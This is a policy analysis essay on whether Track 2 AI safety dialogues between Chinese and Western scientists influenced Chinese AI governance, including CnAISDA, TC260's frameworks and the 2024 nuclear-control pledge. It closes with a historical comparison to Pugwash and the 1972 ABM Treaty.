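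| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mining data, and Chinese users putting secrets into foreign AI products |
| Technological monopoly | Export controls and closed systems that hold other countries back |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | AI that identifies targets and supports commanders' decisions |

All of these fall under *anquan* (安全), the Chinese word that covers both safety and security. A Western researcher would recognise the cyber risk but would be surprised to find American export controls on a list of AI dangers. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of the cyber risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Loss of control, the worry behind most of the dialogues, is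 not among the six. Chen came closest to it when he warned that outsiders could take over popular AI agents and, through them, their users' devices.

When a Chinese official and an American professor both say that AI needs more *anquan*, they may therefore agree on very little. Concern for *anquan* can even be a reason to develop AI faster. If dependence on American technology is a security risk, as Chen believes, then slowing down while China is behind makes the country less secure. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, closer monitoring and more Chinese technology. He wanted innovation to be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", in Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

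Control against speed is a good description of Chen's essay, but the essay is weaker evidence of what the whole government thinks. A minister of state security writes about spies and subversion because that is his job. He may have left out loss of control because it is someone else's responsibility, or because nobody in his ministry takes it seriously, and the essay doesn't show which. SCSP acknowledges that loss of control appears elsewhere in Chinese policy.

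The two kinds of concern overlap most in cybersecurity. A small team in California recently said it had used AI to build a computer worm capable of compromising millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China depends on. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, describes the hacking ability of top models as changing how Beijing sees the danger. Even an official who cares only about Party rule has good reason to fear that worm. This gives safety-minded experts an argument that works on the security agencies, though it may win support only for better cyber defence, not for restraint in building AI.

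### Signs of rising concern in 2026

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi himself said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI presents this as a promising signal. It has an obvious interest in finding such signals, but Chinese officials have to take Xi's speeches seriously, so an expert can now raise the subject without sounding eccentric.

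In September, by contrast, the foreign ministry dismissed talk of AI's dangers as "fearmongering" after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies coordinate to "pace the frontier" and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) discussed the ministry's response alongside Chen's essay, which appeared the same week.

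These positions can be reconciled. Xi wants safeguards, which need not slow AI development. A general slowdown would leave American companies ahead, and the heads of those companies proposed it while Washington was restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese official could sincerely fear loss of control and still suspect a trick. The episode does show that concern about catastrophe had not made a slowdown acceptable to Beijing, at least when Americans proposed it.

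Then, on 16 November, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an article about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities. The article warned that an AI system could form aims its makers never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the warning about human survival doesn't depend on the translation.

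It is harder to judge how much official weight the article carries. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, and its editors would only publish a warning of human extinction deliberately. But some readers took the piece as the journal's own view, and it did not call for anyone to slow down. The journal has also published quite different material this year. In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026) stressed in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape") that faster AI development was a strategic question for China. In July, the journal published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a human tool"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026).

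Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests models for safety and belongs to CnAISDA, the network that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes. Members of the safety community can thus also advocate acceleration, and they can hold both views sincerely, as many people at American laboratories do. A count of institutions that work on safety will therefore overstate how many would press for restraint.

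### Sincere conviction and diplomatic use

There is a strong case that the best-known individuals are sincere. Singer and colleagues trace concern among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s, when it brought few diplomatic rewards. Chinese researchers have since built tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, which is more work than they would need to do just to impress foreigners. Yao has little need for more prestige. The community has also grown from a few worried scientists into a set of institutes with staff and published methods.

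Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that it matters. As far as anyone outside knows, the public warnings have not stopped any Chinese company from launching a product. They also suit China's diplomacy, which presents the country as a responsible power and favours global rules made through the United Nations. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and their 2025 study found few signs that the network would test models or regulate developers at home. If the leadership wanted to look careful without slowing its companies, it could let respected scientists say alarming things abroad and give them no power.

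Both accounts could be true, because the scientists can be sincere even if the state is using them. The evidence so far fits the view that they are sincere and that their prominence has grown faster than their authority. Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article make it more likely that they will gain authority, but neither gave Zeng or Yao a say over what Chinese laboratories build.

More speeches at the UN would not help settle the question, since both accounts predict them. The Asia Society plans to watch whether Zeng joins the Chinese team for the official dialogue with the United States. That would be encouraging, though a government that wanted him for show would invite him too. It would mean much more if the CAC held back a Chinese model because it failed a test for biological misuse or loss of control. The regulator already has the power to do this, and doing so would set back a Chinese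 company to guard against a danger unrelated to political content. Money and legal authority for a national testing body would also count, as would an article in the Chinese press in which Zeng named a Chinese company and criticised its plans for self-improving AI.

The lack of such evidence isn't conclusive, because much of Chinese policy is secret. An official could tell DeepSeek to delay a release, and foreigners might never hear of it.

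No comparable community is visible in Russia. Some Russians write about catastrophic AI risk, but none has Yao's combination of scientific fame and official favour. Russia also did not sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. A Western organiser looking for Russian counterparts would have to start with individual researchers or arms control experts, who mainly work on nuclear weapons.

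## Have AI safety dialogues changed Chinese policy?

Foreign contact has had its clearest effect on CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Official Chinese documents also contain ideas that Chinese and Western scientists had promoted together, though the drafters could have found most of them elsewhere. Nobody has shown that a dialogue led to a binding safety rule for Chinese developers.

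### The main channels

IDAIS is the best-known series. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from companies' AI laboratories. Its local partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's own Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai.

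Participants spend a few days discussing research and drafting a joint statement, which at several meetings they have then presented to influential people. In Beijing in March 2024, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but this is weak evidence of support because hosts are usually polite. The signatures are better evidence. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research both signed, so the proposed limits had some support inside companies that would have to obey them.

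| Meeting | Danger the signatories stressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | "Red lines" that developers must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Severe risks that cross borders | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, research on verification |
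| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Compulsory safety evaluations and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Joint prevention by states, protection for infrastructure, stronger safeguards on models |

The requests became more specific over time, and in London the main subject changed from loss of control to misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They treated loss of control as a further challenge and said the cyber threat should serve as a warning of it. The change of subject brought IDAIS closer to what both governments already feared. That probably made the statement easier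 for officials to accept, but it also makes any influence harder to detect.

The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua are more private and deal with AI in national security. Several of the American participants have held senior government posts, including Ryan Hass, who advised Barack Obama on China, and R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded after seven years of these meetings, Edelman said the talks are useful to officials because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" themselves and can deny any connection with ideas that turn out badly. Hass described the progress as jagged, with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved things forward quickly.

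At least eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI took place between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, and Concordia AI has counted twelve Track 2 series. Most of these dialogues publish little, so outsiders know far more about IDAIS than about others that may have mattered as much.

The Bletchley summit, an official meeting, put Chinese scientists and officials in the same rooms as the foreigners who were building the first safety institutes. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. China already had a position on AI governance when its delegation arrived, having published its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier.

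### The founding of CnAISDA

The idea of a national safety institute came from abroad. In their Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's origins to Bletchley, drawing on interviews they checked against hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes there, a group of well-connected Chinese experts began to want one for China.

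It took fifteen months to set up a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, joined a safety panel at a major Beijing AI conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and in September he showed a slide at the UN with a name close to the final one. The network launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, and Fu Ying presented it to foreigners as China's equivalent of their institutes.

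China would probably have created some counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes even if IDAIS had never met. Ten jurisdictions had institutes by the time of the Paris summit, and information about the British one was public. China also had a diplomatic reason to act, because the institutes had formed an international network without it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted CnAISDA as a way to claim a place among them.

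Without the dialogues, though, CnAISDA might have had a different purpose. France and India had both been at Bletchley, but when they announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders, by contrast, circulated a document in Paris about AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". They wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds, meaning measurable signs that a system is becoming dangerous. IDAIS had proposed red lines in Beijing eleven months earlier and discussed early warning thresholds in Venice five months earlier. Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng and Fu had signed both statements, and Yao's Shanghai institute co-hosted the launch.

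This is about the strongest public evidence of transfer available. The same people promoted the same unusual ideas first in an unofficial dialogue and then through a body with government support. The Chinese version of the document is a little weaker, however. It keeps the red lines but calls only for "early warning" about dangerous systems, with no mention of thresholds. The network's name also puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese.

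The founders' accounts deserve some caution, because people who built an institution have reason to stress how hard they worked for it. Some of the researchers who describe it aren't quite outsiders either. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and the Carnegie Endowment's president signed the Venice statement. This doesn't make the study wrong, but it does mean that most of the evidence comes from people who believe in this kind of work.

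Singer and colleagues made modest claims about what CnAISDA could do. In June 2025 it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Its website was only in English. Later that year, the same researchers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, reported little change, although an official from China's planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA.

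CnAISDA has since become more active, at least as a host. During the World AI Conference in July 2026, it organised a closed-door meeting on AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people came, including delegates from the United States, Britain and India. Yao described Tsinghua's work on automated safety tests, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a way to grade how well organisations manage AI safety. CnAISDA promised to advance research on evaluation and still described its role as "representing China".

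CnAISDA now promotes technical work, but its members do the testing. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), regularly runs safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists tests of coding models, AI smartphones and other products. Companies register to take part. There is no public sign that CnAISDA can demand access to a model or delay its release.

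Shanghai AI Laboratory offers a more concrete example of foreign influence. When it tested Chinese and foreign models for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, software from the British institute. Years of scientific exchange might have led to this shared testing method, but Inspect is free, and Chinese engineers could have started using it without any contact with the institute.

### The Third Plenum and the Politburo's 2025 study session

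In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social goals for the next five years. Their decision included the aim of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". IDAIS scientists had met senior officials in Beijing four months earlier. Some observers took the goal as a sign that the leadership was worried about the most advanced AI.

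The surrounding text gives mixed support for this. The drafters put the goal in a passage on public safety that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests they had large-scale harm in mind. But the Party's official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", not loss of control. A senior official from Jiangsu province later called for research on "frontier safety technology" in *People's Daily*. He was interpreting the goal, however, and may not have known what its drafters intended.

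A simpler explanation is that China was continuing to expand its AI regulation, after issuing rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A promise to build a general system for supervising AI was a natural next step, especially since the decision used the broad word *anquan*. The sentence would very likely have appeared without any foreign dialogue. The dialogues may have affected how people used the sentence afterwards, because experts who wanted a safety institute could now say they were carrying out a Party decision.

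In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group of about two dozen people, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took Xi's remarks at the session as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

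That is possible, but the proposed measures are weak evidence for it. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese security policy, and together they form the title of a chapter in the Cybersecurity Law passed in 2016. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the expert who lectured the Politburo, had signed none of the three IDAIS statements published by then. The session also came three months after DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could compete with the best American laboratories. Even without foreign prompting, Chinese leaders now had to consider that an accident might begin in China.

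The change between 2025 and 2026 is more striking, because in his July 2026 speech Xi tied much the same measures to preventing loss of control. Chinese safety experts had been pressing that argument for years, at home and through IDAIS, but models had also become much more capable in the meantime. Only internal papers, such as a memo from one of the experts to Xi's office, could show how much each influenced the change.

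### Loss of control in China's safety framework

China has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, so researchers can compare three versions. TC260, the internet regulator's cybersecurity standards committee, is responsible for the framework.

The most suggestive overlap is in a short passage of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Six months earlier, the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. The framework's drafters could have borrowed these ideas from the signatories, or found them in English-language or Chinese research papers. By the spring of 2024, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, some of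 which tested models for "power-seeking". The parallel shows that an international scientific vocabulary had reached Chinese officials, but it can't show how.

Officials gave the subject more attention in 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to an appendix that lists human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. The drafters called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. They also proposed removing sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data.

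Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mostly for Chinese readers. TC260 published it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. This is evidence against the sceptics' argument that Chinese talk of catastrophe is aimed at foreigners. An official who only wanted to impress foreigners would be unlikely to do it through a standards committee's guidance to Chinese companies and ministries.

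In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 podcast, Sheehan said he had asked people involved in the 2025 version what the new passages meant. They told him that these risks were on the agenda but that they hadn't decided what to think about them. He attributed the change in Chinese thinking largely to the development of the technology, and partly to groups inside China that had pushed the subject until leaders paid attention. Foreign dialogues could have helped those groups, but he did not list them as a main cause.

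TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for attention to whether the speed and direction of AI development could exceed human prediction and control. This third version also adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. A page after the warning, however, it calls innovation and development the "first priority". According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), the regulator's research bodies worked on the text with scientific institutes and companies. Several Chinese participants in foreign dialogues work at such institutes, which gives them a possible way to influence the framework.

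Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest link between the dialogues and Chinese policy. He attended the IDAIS meeting that his laboratory co-hosted in July 2025. By the following spring he was chairing a new working group on AI safety standards, which Sheehan described and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* covered in more detail. His deputies come from the national cyber emergency centre, a police ministry research institute and similar bodies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou asked it to anticipate the risks of advanced AI and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results.

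Participants in an international dialogue would be pleased to hear an insider say this to police and cybersecurity officials. But Zhou almost certainly got the job because he runs one of China's leading state-backed laboratories, and would have had it without IDAIS. If the dialogue had any effect, it probably added to his knowledge of foreign testing and his interest in mutual recognition.

There is also evidence that experts of any kind don't have much influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited effect on policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because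 it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

Without the dialogues, China would still have had a framework, because the regulator wanted one to guide its standards. It would probably still have covered loss of control, though perhaps later or in less detail.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in unofficial, or "Track Two", talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level" (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026).

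Shanahan was there, and he is right that experts had discussed the subject for years. The stronger claim, that the agreement would have been impossible without those discussions, is harder to accept. The United States had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. American officials therefore had the idea and a reason to want China to make the same commitment. In November 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to make such a pledge at their summit in California. They did not, but the report suggests that officials were working on the idea a year before Lima.

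Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, described to ChinaTalk an effort made mostly by officials. His colleagues pushed hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda, and Beijing gave them "a cold shoulder". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised it with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. Gewirtz believes the Chinese eventually saw that the world expected leadership from the two strongest powers and that they had little to lose by agreeing to talk. He wasn't sure whether the Americans had persuaded them or simply worn them down.

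His account concerns AI safety in general, and a former official may well overlook what unofficial experts did, while Shanahan may overstate it. But his account also makes the official talks in Geneva look less important. Hass called that meeting "shambolic", and according to the Carnegie Endowment only the Americans brought technical experts. It seems unlikely that such a meeting produced the nuclear agreement by itself.

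The best evidence that unofficial talks can feed into official ones comes from military diplomacy rather than AI. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the US government used unofficial "Track 2" meetings to suggest how the talks could resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then took the ideas back into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023.

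Beran's testimony is more useful than general praise for dialogue because she was inside the government and described a specific sequence of events, although she is also about to lead an organisation that runs Track 2 meetings. But in her example, the government supplied the ideas and used the unofficial experts to test them. If the nuclear agreement happened in the same way, the dialogues let Chinese experts examine an American proposal and tell Beijing that it wasn't a trap. The two governments might well have agreed on the same sentence without this help, but perhaps not by November 2024.

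It is also unclear whether China changed more than its stated position. There is no evidence that it had planned to let AI decide when to launch a nuclear weapon. The agreement has no means of verification, and it does not cover AI systems that might advise a leader or detect an incoming attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed building on the agreement with more detailed ways to assess and control these risks.

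### What brought about the 2026 talks

Unofficial dialogues continued through the two years in which the governments held no formal talks on AI risks, which suggests that the dialogues did not by themselves bring officials back to formal talks. The obstacle was partly in Washington. J. D. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", and according to Gewirtz the new administration did not want any dialogue on the subject.

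The situation changed in the spring of 2026 with the arrival of Claude Mythos. Anthropic briefed the US government on the model's ability to find security flaws, and Gewirtz ties the administration's change of attitude directly to this. Just before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, an American official told reporters that the leaders might discuss whether to open "a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Sheehan's impression, which he said was not based on inside information, was that it was the American side that was pushing for talks. Some of his contacts found Chinese officials shaken by Mythos, while others heard them dismiss it as one more cyber problem.

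In London that April, the scientists at IDAIS had warned about hackers, and in May Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The scientists and the US Treasury were probably reacting to the same new models, though the scientists' warning may have influenced the Treasury.

Security incidents matter more for what happened after Trump and Xi agreed to talk. The attack on Hugging Face came two months too late to explain that decision, but it could help explain the September agreement on an incident channel.

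New capabilities probably explain the timing of the official talks, but the unofficial talks may still have influenced their content and quality. Hass wanted both governments to agree on an agenda before they met, to avoid repeating Geneva. Participants in the unofficial talks had spent seven years listening to each other and could tell officials where agreement was likely. Shanahan told NPR that he had lately noticed a shift among Chinese participants, who now admitted that China was behind in some areas but thought AI "too important not to have these dialogues". An American official could use that information whether or not the dialogue had caused the shift.

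Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes a similarly modest view of the talks on economics and AI that he takes part in. He told NPR that they provide a "road map" of each side's views and likely reactions and can gain time, but that they need some government support and can't replace leadership. His description fits the events of 2026 better than the idea that a few scientists persuaded two governments to negotiate.

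### What Chinese developers have to do

So far the visible changes have been in words and institutions. Foreign ideas have also reached Chinese companies, but as promises they can ignore. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds and to act if their models crossed them. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry published a Chinese version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

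Singer and colleagues see this as a promising way to spread safety ideas, because a Chinese body had adapted a foreign promise for its own purposes. The companies' later behaviour is less encouraging. CnAISDA reissued the promises in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on severe risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. By that autumn, according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Developers elsewhere had a mixed record too.

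Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' tests for severe risks are nowhere near the American standard, and he blames this partly on regulation. The government already requires so much compliance work, mainly on political content, that the companies are reluctant to add voluntary tests. American companies have historically faced few rules and put more effort into voluntary testing.

Although the Safety Governance Framework is only guidance, Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told Chinese state television that regulators could use the 2026 version as a standard when they judge a company. His interview appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). A company that expects to be judged this way might comply without a formal order, and foreigners would find such compliance difficult to see.

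Guidance can also become binding rules, and in China this can happen quickly. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and a list of planned standards in January 2025, and it put standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect within a year of the framework. The government already strongly supported labelling because it worries about rumours and deepfakes. Work on loss of control has moved more slowly. Regulators finalised another set of binding rules in April 2026, but those rules covered human-like chatbots and addressed addiction and harm to children.

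Some companies have recently become more careful on their own. The index of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September and October 2026 mentions a staged release of Zhipu's new model, GLM-5.3, and limits on the ability of Moonshot's Kimi to carry out cyberattacks. The companies might have taken these steps without the dialogues, although Zhipu's chief executive did sign the IDAIS statement in Beijing. After Mythos, any company with a capable model had reason to fear what criminals might do with it and how its government would react.

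Requiring developers to test models for loss of control before release would be a different kind of result, because they would have to pay for the test and might fail it. If China ever adopts such a requirement, Zhou's working group may well write the first draft, and its early papers would show whether the wording came from IDAIS, the British institute's published methods or China's own security agencies.

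## What did contact between scientists do for Cold War arms control?

The dialogue between scientists that preceded the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best candidate for one that changed a rival's policy. The treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to leaving nearly all of their territory undefended against nuclear missiles. American scientists had been urging this on Soviet colleagues since 1964, when most people in Moscow thought it was plainly good to defend a country from attack. There is decent evidence that some of those colleagues changed their minds, but it is much less certain that Soviet leaders needed their advice to sign.

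### Pugwash and the US-Soviet study group

The Pugwash conferences grew out of an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954. The explosion was far larger than planned, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate who paid for the meeting. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), participants came as individuals, talked in private and then published a general statement.

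By 1962 the annual conference had 175 delegates, too many to argue about one weapon at length. According to Kubbig's *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* ("Communicators in the Cold War", 1998), participants at the 1960 conference in Moscow had already suggested a smaller US-Soviet group, which became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired it, the physicist Richard Garwin recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista finds that these extra meetings were crucial because the main conferences alone gave the Americans too little time to persuade anyone.

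The Americans worked out their ideas among themselves, not with the Soviets. Around 1960 Doty belonged to an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT whose participants included Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, both later national security advisers. According to Adler, the US government adopted these experts' theory as its basis for negotiation, and the theory then spread to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists who listened to Doty were hearing early forms of ideas that became American policy.

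### How defences can make war more likely

The American argument has two parts, and invented numbers help explain both. Suppose each superpower has 100 missiles, half on land and half hidden in submarines, and thinks it can deter an attack as long as 50 would get through. Both then build defences that can stop 60 missiles. Only 40 missiles from a full launch would now get through, so each side builds at least 10 more to get back to 50, and both have spent a great deal of money without becoming safer.

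The effect in a crisis is worse. Without defences, a country that struck first might destroy all 50 of its rival's land-based missiles, but the 50 at sea would still hit back. With defences on both sides, 40 of the attacker's 100 missiles get through and destroy 40 of the victim's land-based missiles. The attacker's defences can stop all 60 that the victim has left, so each government would know that whoever fired first might escape retaliation.

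Real defences would have been far less reliable than this, as the scientists also pointed out. They argued that a determined enemy could defeat such defences with fairly simple countermeasures. But a government unsure how well its rival's defences worked would still want more missiles. The US military reacted to Soviet defences in roughly this way. It planned massive nuclear strikes on the anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

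Many Soviets found the argument strange. According to Unredacted, they regarded defence as "moral" and nuclear attack as "immoral". Soviet generals also still planned to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so they had little reason to worry that defences would reward a first strike.

In talks with Soviet scientists in 1964, American scientists proposed a treaty to limit missile defences, according to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989). The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical that January. Two Americans who met him again later in the year, after further informal talks, found him more sympathetic. Von Hippel, a physicist who took part in similar exchanges in the 1980s, writes that two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. His source for this is a footnote by Raymond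 Garthoff, who had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States.

### From Glassboro to Moscow, 1967–1972

In December 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, drafted a memo telling President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy missile defences around Moscow, and perhaps elsewhere (Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966)). American generals wanted their own system. McNamara opposed a large one, and Johnson held off while he tried to interest Soviet leaders in talks. British ministers also raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London in February 1967.

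Kosygin met Johnson that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" when McNamara explained over lunch why missile defences were dangerous. The American record, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that Kosygin gave a conditional answer, which accounts of the ABM Treaty often treat as a flat rejection. He said that the trouble came from offensive weapons, and he was shocked that McNamara had publicly compared the prices of offence and defence. But he also said he would agree if the talks covered "the entire complex of the arms race in offensive and defensive weapons", and Johnson assured him that they would. Two days later Kosygin added that he saw little hope for disarmament while the United States was fighting in Vietnam and the Middle East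 remained unsettled.

The Soviet position therefore changed less between 1967 and 1972 than the usual story suggests. The two governments eventually limited both offensive and defensive weapons, as Kosygin had wanted. Soviet leaders did have to accept that each side should have almost no missile defences, which is what the American scientists had been arguing for.

A declassified American memo, published by the research group National Security Archive, records a Soviet diplomat indicating that his government had debated the problem at length after Glassboro. He complained that diplomats struggled in these debates because opponents of an agreement, apparently in the military, raised technical points that a physicist like Artsimovich could dispute but a diplomat couldn't. He also thought Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin in private rather than before a large audience.

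Meanwhile, the unofficial talks continued. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them. Evangelista reports that the disagreement came to the leadership's attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. At a Pugwash conference in Sochi in 1969, Time described Millionshchikov chasing a frisbee thrown by Marshall Shulman, a Russia specialist from Columbia University.

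The official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, more than a year late because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. In 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital against missiles. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, according to the National Security Archive, but they accepted. This was awkward for the Americans, because Congress would pay only for a few sites to protect missile silos. The final treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one near a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

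### The evidence that scientists mattered

The scientists deserve credit for the Soviet signature only if every step in the table is true. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

| Step | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Americans persuaded important Soviet scientists | Americans saw the head of the Soviet delegation change his mind during 1964 | Few Soviet records show what the scientists thought |
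| The Soviet scientists needed the meetings | They had almost no other chance to discuss the subject with Americans | Some Soviet citizens who never attended reached the same view by themselves |
| They told their leaders | They had personal ties to the top leadership and to its arms control commission | Hardly any record survives of what they said |
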